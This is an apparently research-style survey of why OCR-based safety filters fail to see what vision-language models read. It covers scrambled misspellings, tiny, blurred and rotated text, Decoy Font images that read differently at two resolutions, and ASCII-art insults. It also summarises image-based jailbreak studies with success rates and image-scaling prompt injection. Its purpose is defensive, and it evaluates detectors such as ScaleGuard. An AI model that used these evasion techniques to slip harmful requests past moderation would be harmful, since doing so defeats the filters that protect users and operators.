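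Lee and colleagues infer that the model restores a word when the misspelling barely changes the word's internal representation. But the last layer comes just before the output, so if the model is about to write "problem" in both cases, its final vectors will be similar. The similarity may therefore result from the correction rather than cause it. Testing this would require changing the vectors directly and seeing whether the answer changes.

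In the same experiment, Qwen3-VL-4B restored short scrambled words more often than long ones. It restored 18 of 208 words with four to six letters, 2 of 63 with seven, and none of 138 with eight or more. Too few words were restored to tell whether this is a sharp cutoff, as the team describes it, or a gradual decline. If the model's true rate for long words were 2%, it would still have about a 6% chance of restoring none of the 138. A decline of some kind makes sense, since scrambling can move more letters in a long word.

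### Is the language prior responsible?

The three classes of reader differ in many ways besides their language priors, so comparing versions of one model is useful. *LinguDistill* (2026) describes a training method that strengthens the language ability of a small VLM. On 50 images of strings that aren't words, the version with the stronger language prior made 11 mistakes and the comparison version made 4. One of the extra mistakes was reading "PEAEC" as "peace".

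The amount of visual detail also matters. DeepSeek-OCR can compress a page to different degrees. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested it on pages of random letters, where a language prior doesn't help. Its precision fell from 88% on ordinary text to 20% in the most compressed mode, and from 98% to 62% in a mode that keeps more detail. The precision of the traditional PaddleOCR-v5 fell only from 94% to 90%.

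Liang and colleagues also show that the prior can produce the wrong word. DeepSeek-OCR turned "ayreadl" into "already", as a human reader would, but it turned "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", into "expected". A filter would then check its keyword list for a correctly spelled word that the writer didn't intend.

Karamolegkou and colleagues found a similar difference between VLMs and traditional engines in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When they scrambled the letters as much as possible, the median character error rate rose by 11 to 42 points for five VLMs and by 3 to 6 points for two traditional engines. They caution that the VLMs might simply be misreading unfamiliar letter sequences rather than correcting them. They also compared the probability of each piece of output with and without the image. For olmOCR-2, the image contributed less to wrong Greek words than to smaller errors, as we would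 expect if the language prior supplied those words. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the image contributed more to the wrong words. The language prior probably explains many of these errors, but not all of them.

### One misspelled word and three text checks

Suppose a museum's chatbot doesn't take questions about the garden or the restaurant, because other staff handle them. A visitor uploads a picture of a printed note asking when the "gadren" opens, or when the "retsaurant" does. The OCR engine copies both words exactly, and the string goes to one of three text checks:

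| Text check | "gadren" | "retsaurant" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match keyword list | Missed | Missed |
| Approximate match, error rate up to 0.3 | 2/6 = 0.33, missed | 2/10 = 0.20, caught |
| Language model asked what the note is about | Probably caught | Probably caught |

Exact matching is still used commercially. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes an exact-match word filter that customers can use to block profanity or the names of competitors.

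The second row uses the default limit of FuzzyOCR, the 2006 spam plug-in that tolerated some reading errors. Swapping two neighbouring letters counts as two substitutions, which is too many for a six-letter word. The museum could raise the limit to 0.34, but then "golden", which also differs from "garden" in two letters, would match, and the chatbot would refuse questions about golden coins. A better remedy is to count a swap as a single edit, which gives 1/6 = 0.17 for "gadren" and leaves "golden" at 0.33.

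A language model can judge the note by its meaning. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) gave GPT-4 passages in which only the first and last letters of each word were in place. GPT-4 answered 96.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 96.7% for the original passages. The weaker GPT-3.5 fell from 92.5% to 83.9%, so a small classifier may miss more. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* describes the product's other filters, which cover broad categories such as hate and insults. Such a filter doesn't need to match a particular spelling, but it still has to interpret the misspelled text.

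The OCR engine made no mistake in any of these cases. A less faithful engine might have helped by returning "garden", which the exact-match list would have caught. But even InternVL3.5-4B restored only about 5% of the scrambled words on FaithC4's pages, which would hardly improve a keyword filter. A more direct solution is to run a spelling corrector on the OCR output. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, discusses such two-step systems and notes that people misspell words deliberately to escape moderation. The filter should also check the uncorrected string, in case the corrector changes a listed word.

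### Copying a word and understanding it

FaithC4 measures only transcription. A target model could copy "gadren" letter for letter when asked for a transcription and still tell the visitor when the garden opens. The low restoration rates therefore don't show that VLMs fail to understand scrambled words.

Studies of ordinary language models suggest that they often understand scrambled words. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inner letters of words of at least ten letters and tracked how three of Meta's Llama models represented them. The final representation almost matched that of the original word when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but the similarity reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. Qwen3-VL-4B never restored a word of that length in its answers, but it may well have recovered the meaning of some.

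English also makes the task fairly easy. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti (2025) proposes that scrambling the inner letters makes few words indistinguishable, and that those few, such as "form" and "from", usually appear in different contexts.

A VLM may even handle misspellings in an image better than a text classifier handles the same misspellings in a string. In *See the Text*, Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to read questions as images. When they added typos to a set of exam questions, its accuracy fell less than the original model's did on typed text. Their explanation is that a typo can change how a language model splits a word into tokens, but it changes only a small area of an image. The image-reading model also started with lower accuracy (52.5%, compared with 61.9%), so it had less room to fall. If the result holds for larger models, a classifier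 could receive a perfect transcription and still understand less than the target model.

A VLM may not reliably recover a disguised word. The model that Xing and colleagues trained unscrambled only 12.5% of jumbled words. *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors* (Liang and Zhang, 2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude and other models did much worse than people at correcting real misspellings in images. A proper test of a filter would ask the target model questions that it could answer only by understanding the misspelled words, and run the filter's text check on the same images. It should also include misspellings that people make naturally, since a program generated those in FaithC4.

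### OCR products with a language prior

OCR products that adopt VLMs acquire a language prior, but its effect on the output varies by product. Training a model to transcribe doesn't reliably suppress the prior. Of the 15 systems in FaithC4, olmOCR-2 and LightOnOCR-2 had the highest shares of errors that were restored words, and both are OCR-specialised. MinerU2.5-Pro is also OCR-specialised but restored almost nothing. Size isn't a good guide either, because in two families of Qwen models the effect stopped growing at about 4 billion parameters.

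In a separate run, Lee and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-4B to copy everything exactly and correct nothing. Scrambling then raised WER by 1.07 points instead of 2.04, but WER on clean pages went up from 0.29% to 0.66%.

A language prior can also make an OCR reader report text that isn't there. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, compared 17 systems on 175 microfilmed pages from the time of Uruguay's military dictatorship. The VLMs generally read the damaged scans more accurately. The best had a median character error rate of 1.7%, against 5.7% for docTR and 11.9% for Tesseract. But some VLMs added names to lists of people, or replaced one person or country with another, often where the print was perfectly legible. When a patch contained no readable text, most of the VLMs shown wrote plausible words there, although the general models had been instructed to mark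 such patches as illegible.

The vision-language models were also inconsistent about spelling. Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas", a misspelling of the Spanish word for bees, but left "permamentes" unchanged. A filter operator therefore can't rely on such a model either to preserve misspellings or to correct them. If the model invents a word that is on the keyword list, the filter could block an innocent page. If it replaces a listed word with another plausible word, the filter could miss the listed word, and there would be no garbled text to signal the error.

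Faithful copying matters most for strings that no language prior can predict, such as a phone number or a product code on a list of known frauds. Lee and colleagues tested this with ten-character product codes in 150 real documents. The median score was 93.5% when an OCR system transcribed the page and a language model then picked out the codes, and 68.6% when a VLM read the page directly. The score penalises both missed and false codes. The comparison is biased toward the two-step method, because its language model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the VLMs had only 2 to 4 billion parameters.

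Gardella and colleagues suggest combining several OCR systems, since traditional engines and VLMs seem to fail in different places. A filter could check both a traditional engine's literal copy and a VLM's transcription, and flag the image if either contained forbidden text. This would catch more disguised words than either system alone, but it would also raise the false alarms of both.

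## Small, blurred and rotated text: where each reader stops reading

Small, blurred or rotated text differs from misspelled text in that its words are correct but hard to see. As the damage gets worse, every reader eventually fails to recover them. If the OCR engine fails at a lower level of damage than the target model, an OCR filter will check the wrong words, or none, at levels where the model still reads the right ones.

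The range in which a vision-language model can read text but an OCR engine can't is wide for sideways text and for labels filmed from a distance. There may be no such range for mildly blurred print, and in very large images the engine may read text that the model can't.

### Labels filmed from further and further away

Tang and Shin recruited people online to film packaging, books and other objects with text on them while walking backwards. The median height of the text fell from 28 pixels in the first frame to 10.9 in the last, and blur and video compression further degraded it. Tang and Shin ran OCR engines and VLMs on the frames and scored how well the words in each transcription matched the true text, ignoring their order, with 1 as a perfect score.

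On the sharp first frames, Google's OCR service scored 0.82 and Hawkeye, a small VLM that Tang and Shin trained for this task, scored 0.89. Over all the frames, Hawkeye scored 0.73, EasyOCR 0.30 and Tesseract 0.16. GPT-6 Astra and two other large general VLMs scored between 0.71 and 0.74 on a test set made up mostly of the same frames, so Hawkeye's training isn't the main reason for its lead over EasyOCR and Tesseract.

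Two scores on one frame can't differ by more than 1, and Hawkeye's average was 0.43 higher than EasyOCR's, so Hawkeye must have transcribed at least 43% of the frames better. Some of this gap probably has little to do with distance, because curved labels in several typefaces are hard for EasyOCR and Tesseract even close up.

The true text for each video came from its clear opening, so a VLM could also earn credit for guessing words that were no longer visible. Such guesses can be wrong. In an example from *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Optical Character Recognition in Dynamic Video Environments* (2025), some of the text in a video frame is partly hidden. EasyOCR returned near gibberish. Claude and Gemini recovered more of the text but expanded "BASE" to "baseline", and GPT-4 completed a half-hidden word as "Fitness".

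### How many pixels a letter needs

In these household videos, VLMs began to lose accuracy when the text was about 20 pixels high. Tang and Shin also made clean digital eye charts, on which most current models still read at least 90% of the characters at about 5 pixels. Older models needed slightly more, up to 7.2 pixels for GPT-4o. The two limits differ by a factor of four because a 20-pixel letter filmed by a moving phone contains much less detail than a 20-pixel letter drawn by a computer. (The limits also matter when a VLM moderates images for people, who may read small or faint text that the VLM misses.)

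The size of the whole image matters too, as Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, showed with random five-character codes, which a language prior can't help a model guess. They printed the codes at ten sizes on plain backgrounds of four widths. This is the height, in pixels, at which a model read half the codes exactly right at its default setting or an equivalent one:

| Model | 1,024 pixels wide | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,000 |
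|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | Image rejected |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

Most of the increase comes from shrinking. Claude's service reduces the widest image to little more than a quarter of its width, so an 8-pixel letter reaches the model about 2 pixels high. Google Cloud's OCR service would still work from the original, which is within its size limit, so it might read a small line that Claude can't. Vohra and Xu didn't test an OCR engine, but if one did read the line, the worst result would be a false alarm. (Shrinking can also change which words a picture appears to contain, if someone designs it to.)

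The OCR engine loses this advantage if the model can zoom in. Vohra and Xu also asked questions about small details in large photographs. When they cut each photograph into up to nine tiles and sent them with an overview, the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models rose by 11 to 14.5 percentage points.

### Receipts turned sideways and upside down

Goswami, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Straight*, gave the same rotated receipts to traditional engines and VLMs. They used 347 scanned receipts, divided evenly between upright, upside down and the two sideways positions. The score is the share of four fields, such as the date and the total, that a reader got right. For the last column, a separate network first detected the rotation and turned each receipt upright:

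| Reader | All upright | Rotated | Rotated, then straightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 49.1% | 24.1% | 49.0% |
| docTR | 64.5% | 15.6% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | 36.1% | 29.1% | 35.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.3% | 47.8% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 46.6% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72.6% | 68.2% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1% | 69.7% | 70.1% |

A quarter of the receipts in the middle column were still upright. docTR scored about 16%, roughly what it would get from those alone, so it evidently recovered almost nothing from the rotated ones. Rotation barely affected Gemini 2.5 Flash's score. By subtraction, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right and docTR wrong on at least 54% of the fields, compared with a minimum of about 6% when all the receipts were upright. Not every vision-language model handled rotation this well, since the scores of Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also fell a good deal.

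The VLMs could often read rotated text even when they couldn't identify its rotation. In another test with twelve possible angles, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the correct angle for only 22% of English forms.

Rotation may be the easiest gap between engines and models to close. The straightening network took about half a second per image and restored nearly all of both engines' accuracy. Some engines, including PaddleOCR, already come with an orientation check. An attacker who relies on rotation is therefore assuming that the operator doesn't straighten images first.

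### Blur that an older engine tolerates

Mild image damage doesn't necessarily stop an OCR engine from reading text. In *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?*, Singh (2026) printed 100 Hindi sentences in 40-pixel type and applied mild blur, pixel noise or a temporary loss of resolution. EasyOCR's character error rate (CER) was 2.8% on the clean images and at most 3.1% on the damaged ones. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 1.4% and at most 1.6%. Damage this mild would not have hidden the text from a filter.

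DeepSeek-OCR's failure was surprising because it is the newer kind of OCR system. Under blur its overall CER rose from 3.6% to 111.8%, even though its median was only 1.5%. Two of the 100 sentences made it repeat text in a loop, and one output was nearly 72 times as long as the original. The median doesn't reflect these two failures, which are what an attacker would look for.

The readers differed more on 300 scans of real printed text. EasyOCR had a character error rate (CER) above 50% on 26.3% of the scans and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 0.7%, so on at least a quarter of the scans, Gemini's reading was tolerable and EasyOCR's was not. DeepSeek-OCR had a CER above 50% on 89% of the scans, possibly in part because it was designed for whole pages and the scans showed single words and short phrases. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as EasyOCR overall, so a more capable model doesn't always read a particular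 script better.

### Photographed pages

Phone photographs combine several kinds of damage, such as tilt, shadow and blur. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) compares 58 models on 1,475 pages, each in a clean version, a version with simulated damage and a version that someone had photographed or shared as a compressed screenshot. The score, out of 100, combines text, formulas and tables. These are the average losses from the clean pages:

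| Type of reader | Simulated damage | Photographed or shared |
|---|---|---|
| General VLMs | 1.8 points | 9.3 points |
| Specialised models that read a page in one step | 4.1 points | 13.0 points |
| Specialised systems with several stages | 5.2 points | 14.2 points |

TeleOCR, a specialised system, scored highest on clean pages, at 87.2, but fell to 69.1 on the photographed pages. Gemini 3.6 Flash fell only from 80.0 to 75.7, which was the highest score on the photographed pages. *DocPTBench* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with average declines of 25% for specialised models and 18% for general ones.

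Many of these specialised readers are VLMs, so the figures are weak evidence of how well Tesseract or EasyOCR would perform. However, *Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026) describes failures of traditional tools on skewed and unevenly lit pages, which fits the results for rotated receipts.

OCR-Robust is the benchmark that Cheng and colleagues used to compare direct reading of damaged images with reading from a transcription. It has 812 images, 18 systems and five distortions (two kinds of blur, warping, shifted colours and artificial snow), each at three strengths. Two measures describe how well a system holds up:

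average retention = average of min(accuracy under a distortion / clean accuracy, 1)

worst-case retention = lowest accuracy under any distortion / clean accuracy

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly on clean images and 72%, 60% and 84% under three distortions. The ratios to clean accuracy are 0.9, 0.75 and 1.05, and the last counts as 1. Average retention is then 0.88 and worst-case retention is 0.75.

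These are the results for GPT-5.1, first with the image and then with only a transcription by PaddleOCR-VL-1.5. The lowest accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by worst-case retention:

| Images and method | Clean accuracy | Average retention | Worst-case retention | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and signs, direct | 60.6% | 0.99 | 0.88 | 53% |
| Documents and signs, transcribed | 52.9% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 40% |
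| Charts and tables, direct | 49.7% | 0.93 | 0.76 | 38% |
| Charts and tables, transcribed | 26.4% | 0.98 | 0.81 | 21% |

On charts and tables, transcription kept a larger share of its accuracy than direct reading did, but it started with much lower accuracy. Even at its worst, direct reading was more accurate than transcription was on clean images. The share of accuracy retained is therefore misleading unless accuracy on clean images is reported with it.

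Because PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 is a VLM, OCR-Robust doesn't show how much accuracy a traditional OCR engine would have lost. Cheng and colleagues also chose distortions on which six VLMs had performed very differently in a pilot study. They rejected pixelation, the most damaging of the 18 candidates, because it soon made the letters unrecognisable. The benchmark therefore concentrates on the middle range of difficulty, where readers differ most.

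Two distortions together can also do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. In a small trial, pixelation and snow together lowered GPT-5.1's score by 12.7 percentage points, nearly twice that sum. Other pairs did less damage than their sum.

### What poor legibility costs an attacker

Text that an attacker makes hard for an OCR engine to read may also be unreadable to the target model. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) of Cisco measured this effect. They rendered 1,000 harmful requests as plain black text in twelve font sizes, from 6 to 28 pixels, and sent them to four VLMs. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o judged that the reply contained information that could help with the request.

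From about 10 pixels upwards, larger type made little difference. If we treat the average success rate at those sizes as the rate for readable text, we can see how much of it was left at 6 pixels:

| Model | Average from 10 to 28 pixels | At 6 pixels | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 0.3% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.2% | 1.2% | 7% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.1% | 15.0% | 20% |
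| Qwen3-VL-4B | 44.8% | 23.9% | 53% |

The abstract of the study describes success at 6 pixels as near zero, but that is true only of GPT-4o and Claude. Differences in eyesight probably explain part of the variation. On Tang and Shin's eye charts, every Qwen3-VL model still read well at about 5 pixels, while GPT-4o needed 7.2. (A font size also overstates the height of the letters. In a typical sans-serif font, a capital in 6-pixel type is only about 4 pixels high.)

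The Cisco team also applied distortions to 20-pixel type. Heavy blur, and a combination of blur, noise and low contrast, cut success by 34% to 96%, depending on the model. Relative to the size of the type, the heavy blur was about six to ten times as strong as the blur that EasyOCR could still read through in Singh's test. Neither study tested the wide range between those two levels.

The team also looked for a way to predict these results from the image, using embedding distance. An embedding model converts a text or an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that items with similar content get similar lists. The team scaled each list to length 1 and measured the straight-line distance d between the embedding of the image and that of the text it contained. If θ is the angle between the two lists, then

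d² = 2 − 2 cos θ

The distance is 0 when both lists point the same way and about 1.41 when they are at right angles. With one embedding model, JinaCLIP, larger type reduced the average distance between a picture and its words, from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels. This is equivalent to cos θ rising from 0.20 to 0.41.

Across the twelve font sizes, the correlation between distance and attack success ranged from −0.71 to −0.93 for two embedding models and four targets. A value of −1 would mean that success fell in a straight line as distance grew. But each correlation uses only twelve averages, one per font size, and distance and success both depend on size. The correlations therefore don't show that distance can predict whether a model will read a particular image. More than half of the fall in JinaCLIP's distance also happened at font sizes above 10 pixels, where success had already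 levelled off.

A filter couldn't use this distance directly, because calculating it requires the true text, which the filter is running OCR to find.

A follow-up paper, *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026), reported that computed changes to the pixels restored some models' reading of degraded text. Cisco wrote in a blog post that OCR-based detection "would struggle" with such images. This is plausible for 6-pixel type, but it is an assumption, because neither study reports running an OCR engine on the images, and the follow-up acknowledges that it didn't test detection-based defences. The two studies measured how degradation affects the target model. To find the range in which a filter fails, we would also need to measure how degradation affects OCR.

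### Failure to read and refusal

A low success rate may mean that the model can't read the request, or that it reads the request and refuses. Only the first is a matter of legibility. GPT-4o gave harmful information in 36% of cases with typed requests, but in only 6% to 8% with requests rendered as images in clear type of 10 pixels or more. It could presumably read those images, so most of the difference must come from refusals.

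To sort the failures by cause, Balakrishnan and Mendapara selected 50 requests that had succeeded as typed text on both GPT-4o and Claude but failed as degraded images. When the text was 6 pixels high, GPT-4o reported that it couldn't read 35 of the 50 images and refused 10. When the text was 20 pixels high but turned sideways, GPT-4o couldn't read 12 and refused 28. Claude refused 27 of the sideways requests and returned nothing for 13. Rotation had cut Claude's success rate by about half in the larger study, and these figures suggest that refusals may have contributed a good deal to the drop. But the 50 requests weren't a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for the other 950.

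Harmless text avoids most of the problem. No model refused to read Vohra and Xu's codes, and when the codes were far too small to read, the models almost always reported this. They were less reliable on multiple-choice questions about photographs. On questions where tiles had led to the right answer but the whole photograph hadn't, the two Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 5% to 9% for the two Claude models.

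Models may refuse even an ordinary transcription task. Tang and Shin left out Anthropic's models because they declined to copy long passages from copyrighted books. GPT-5 returned nothing for 14.5% of the video frames with text of 20 pixels or less, but its instructions told it to do so if no text was legible. A scoring program gives an empty reply no credit in either case, so researchers studying legibility need to record why the reply was empty.

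An OCR filter that uses a VLM as its reader shouldn't conclude from an empty output that the image contains no text, because the VLM may have failed to read the text or refused to copy it.

### Training moves the limits

Training can shift the point at which a reader fails. Tang and Shin trained two small Qwen3-VL models on 6,734 video frames with transcriptions, rewarding them for producing the right words. On frames with text of 20 pixels or less, the smaller model's score rose by 14 points and the larger model's by 10. Before training, the models received the same image but tended to read the large print and skip the small print. Some of their apparent inability to see small text was therefore a tendency to leave it out.

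OCR systems are improving in the same way. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes an OCR-specialised model that scored 7.8 points lower on photographed pages than on clean ones, using the same 1,475 pages as above. The gap was 15.0 points for its predecessor, released only a few months earlier.

An OCR system trained on the right kind of image damage can even outperform a VLM, as one did on the blurred images of Vatsi and colleagues. The VLM in that test had no such training, though, and Hawkeye's results suggest that training would have improved it too.

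## Decoy Font: one image that reads differently at two resolutions

Shrinking an image of text set in Decoy Font replaces one readable message with another. Eric Lu, founder of the type company Mixfont, released the font in July 2026 as an experiment in writing that people can read and chatbots can't.

Decoy Font puts two letters in each position of a word, one as a thin, sharp outline and the other as soft, dark shading behind it. Dezeen's *Decoy Font protects messages from being read by AI* (2026) shows a picture in which people usually notice the shaded words "sleep early", but GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 reported only the outlined words, "binge shows". Mixfont's website lets users choose both messages. The downloadable font file produces gibberish outlines instead, which some chatbots flagged as suspicious. Lu told Dezeen that models might read the font easily within a few months.

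### Sharp lines and soft shading

The two layers differ in spatial frequency, which is how often brightness rises and falls over a given distance in an image. Thin lines and crisp edges have a high spatial frequency, while broad shapes and gradual shading have a low one. A picture that combines one layer of each kind is called a hybrid image. The best-known example looks like Albert Einstein up close and Marilyn Monroe from further away.

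Shrinking an image removes its high frequencies first. When a program reduces an image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64, each new pixel blends roughly an 8-by-8 block of old ones. A black line one pixel wide covers 8 of the 64 pixels in a block, so on a white background it becomes a faint grey, about 12% black. A shadow 40 pixels wide shrinks to 5 pixels but stays nearly as dark. Stepping back from the screen or squinting has a similar effect on what a person sees.

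### What people and models read in DecoyBench

DecoyBench, the benchmark in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, contains 300 images in Decoy Font. Each combines two English texts with the same number of words and letters, averaging about four words and 17 characters. The team gave the images to six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at both sizes. One prompt asked for all the text, and the other described the two layers and told the model to read the outlines first, then ignore them and read the shading. Ten people also typed out what they could read.

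These are the shares of texts that each reader got entirely right:

| Reader | Outlines, 512 pixels | Shading, 512 pixels | Outlines, 64 pixels | Shading, 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7% | 96.3% | 0% | 98.7% |
| Six models, simple prompt | 80.3–98.7% | 0% | 0% | 93.7–100% |
| Six models, told about both layers | 94.0–99.7% | 0–1.0% | 0% | 95.0–100% |

At the larger size, the models transcribed the shaded text correctly 6 times in 1,800 attempts with the detailed prompt, and never with the simple one. The detailed prompt led the two Gemini models to return a second text for most images, but that text was nearly always wrong. Sometimes a model got a few letters right and filled in the rest with likely ones, as we might expect from a language prior. More often the second text was unrelated to the shading.

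Some of the information survives inside the model. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, studied similar pictures, in which broad areas of light and dark form the letters. They trained simple classifiers on the vectors from the vision encoder of Qwen3.5-9B. Given one image with such text and one without, a classifier ranked the image with text higher at least 95% of the time. Classifiers for individual letters did much worse, scoring at most 72% for Chinese characters and 61% for Latin letters, where guessing would give 50%. The vectors evidently contain enough information to detect the text, but only weak information about which letters it contains.

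DecoyBench covers only small and mid-sized models, and some commenters on ray__'s Hacker News post *Decoy Font* reported that larger models read both messages after a hint. The benchmark also uses only one font style, at one level of contrast and shading, so a slightly different design might give different results.

The human figures come from only two participants per image, who read it from whatever distance they liked. The same people saw both sizes, and the team didn't report which they saw first. Anyone who saw the small copy first would already have known the words in the large copy's shading.

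### Two copies of one model

DecoyBench suggests that a filter can miss text even when it uses the target model as its reader, if the two copies of the model receive different versions of the image. For example, a filter might read a 64-pixel thumbnail to save money while the target model reads the 512-pixel original. With the picture described by Dezeen, the filter would correctly read and check "sleep early", and the target model would correctly read "binge shows". This is an inference from separate results at the two sizes, since DecoyBench didn't include a filter.

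In practice, versions of an image often differ in size, though usually by less than a factor of eight. Vohra and Xu worked out what several services pass to their models when a user sends a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels:

| Service and setting | Long side of the image the model receives |
|---|---|
| Claude, standard limit | 1,270 pixels |
| Claude, newer models | 2,212 pixels |
| Gemini, low resolution | About 1,300 pixels |
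| Gemini, default | About 2,300 pixels |
| OpenAI, "high" setting | 1,824 pixels |
| OpenAI, default | 4,000 pixels |

The same OpenAI model can therefore receive a letter at full height or at less than half that height, depending on one setting. DecoyBench included no sizes between 512 and 64 pixels, so we can't tell whether such a difference would change which text a model reads.

Resizing can also remove a difference between two images. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) proves that two images with different correct answers can become identical data before they reach the model. Resizing can help an attacker too, because instructions that users can't see at full size may appear when a service shrinks the image (Trail of Bits, *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, 2025).

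Using the same reader for the filter and the target model is therefore not enough unless they also share their preprocessing. The simplest way to do this is to resize the image once, give both the resulting file, and make sure neither changes it again. A traditional OCR engine could receive the same file, but DecoyBench didn't include one, so it is unclear which layer Tesseract or EasyOCR would read.

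### Letters built from smaller characters

ASCII art can also be read in two ways, as small characters or as the larger shape they form. In *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art*, Hua and West (2026) drew 20 offensive English words and 20 offensive Chinese words in ASCII art. They filled the large letters with eight kinds of harmless material, such as solid blocks, digits and cheerful words, and gave the pictures to eight VLMs at ten sizes, from full size down to a tenth.

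They asked each model whether the emotional tone was positive, negative or neutral. The small characters were harmless, so a negative answer suggested that the model had read the large word. In 37 of 62 combinations of model and filling, negative answers became significantly rarer as the pictures got larger. They did not become significantly more common in any combination.

The decline was significant for at least six of the eight models when the small characters were digits, capital letters or words, but for only one when they were solid blocks. Legible small characters apparently interfere with reading the large shape, and shrinking makes them illegible. On pictures filled with Chinese words, two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL, recognised 69% of the offensive words at the smallest size and none at full size, whereas the other six models went from 36% to between 11% and 13%. The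 small words may have interfered more with the Chinese models because those models read Chinese better, but two models are too few to show this.

No single size worked for all the models. For example, Gemini 3 Flash had an estimated size for each filling below which it would detect more than half the words, while Llama 4 Maverick mostly detected fewer than half at every size. Emotional tone is a rough measure of whether a model read the text. In one published answer, Gemini transcribed a disguised insult correctly but called the picture neutral, which counted as a failure.

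Hua and West recommend that moderation systems shrink images before checking them. Checking only the small copy is risky, because in DecoyBench nobody could read the outlines at 64 pixels, and ordinary small print would disappear too. A filter should therefore read both the original and the small copy.

### Reading at several resolutions

Reading each Decoy Font image at two resolutions should recover nearly all the text. With the simple prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 read 98.7% of the outlines at 512 pixels and all the shaded texts at 64 pixels, so two separate requests would have recovered both texts in 98.7% of the images. GPT-5.6 Luna had the weakest results, with 80.3% of the outlines and 98.0% of the shaded texts, but two requests would still have recovered both texts in at least 78.3% of the images.

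Other kinds of image are harder to read. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) tested 11 models on 56 AI-generated scenes with words hidden in them. The models recognised at most 2% of the words at full size and between 91% and 100% after the images were shrunk to 32–128 pixels. The second result is probably inflated, because a model that failed a direct question could be asked whether the correct word was in the picture, and could then just say yes. Peng and colleagues gave reduced copies of the same images to four newer models, which scored 9% to 34%. Two people who were allowed to squint recovered 36% of the words on average.

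Peng and colleagues also tested 1,076 pictures from a working moderation system, mostly profile photos with text blended into them. People transcribed these almost perfectly, scoring 98.6 out of 100 on a measure of how closely the transcription matches the true text. The effect of replacing the original with a small copy varied a great deal between models:

| Model | Original | Reduced to one-eighth | Reduced to 40 by 40 pixels |
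|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |

Shrinking the images greatly helped the Qwen models but had no effect on GPT-6 Astra. The low scores on the original images also show that larger models share the weakness seen in DecoyBench, at least for this kind of text.

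The benefit seems to come mainly from removing fine detail. With the image fixed at 64 tokens, blurring away the detail raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 29.2 to 67.0. Increasing the contrast didn't help.

Giving a model both versions in one request can also make its answers worse. Adding a one-eighth copy to the original raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on the moderation pictures from 26.5 to 59.0, but cut its score on questions about diagrams from 86.7 to 52.4. Its score on questions about documents hardly changed. The loss on diagrams might be acceptable for a filter that only needs to extract text, or the filter might avoid it by sending the two copies in separate requests. Neither option would probably work for a target model that answers users' questions.

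*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes ScaleGuard, a detector that compares a 512-pixel view of an image with nine smaller ones, made at three sizes with three resizing methods. It rejects the image if text that is absent from the large view appears consistently in the small ones. This rule is sensible because shrinking an image makes ordinary text disappear and seldom makes new text appear.

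An attack counted as successful if a model recovered a hidden instruction from the small view but not from the large one. ScaleGuard cut the success rate on 70 attack images from 61.4% to 24.3%. In a separate test on 40 images, after the attacker had one round to adapt, ScaleGuard cut the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. It rejected none of the 70 harmless images in the first test, though with so few images the true false-alarm rate could still be about 4%. Documents with stamps or watermarks might cause more false alarms, since they also contain overlapping text.

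Changing the resizing method would use fewer resources. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence against images designed to change when a program shrinks them. It probably wouldn't stop Decoy Font, whose shading survives plain averaging. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the attack succeeded 67% of the time when resizing averaged neighbouring pixels, compared with 68% without a defence.

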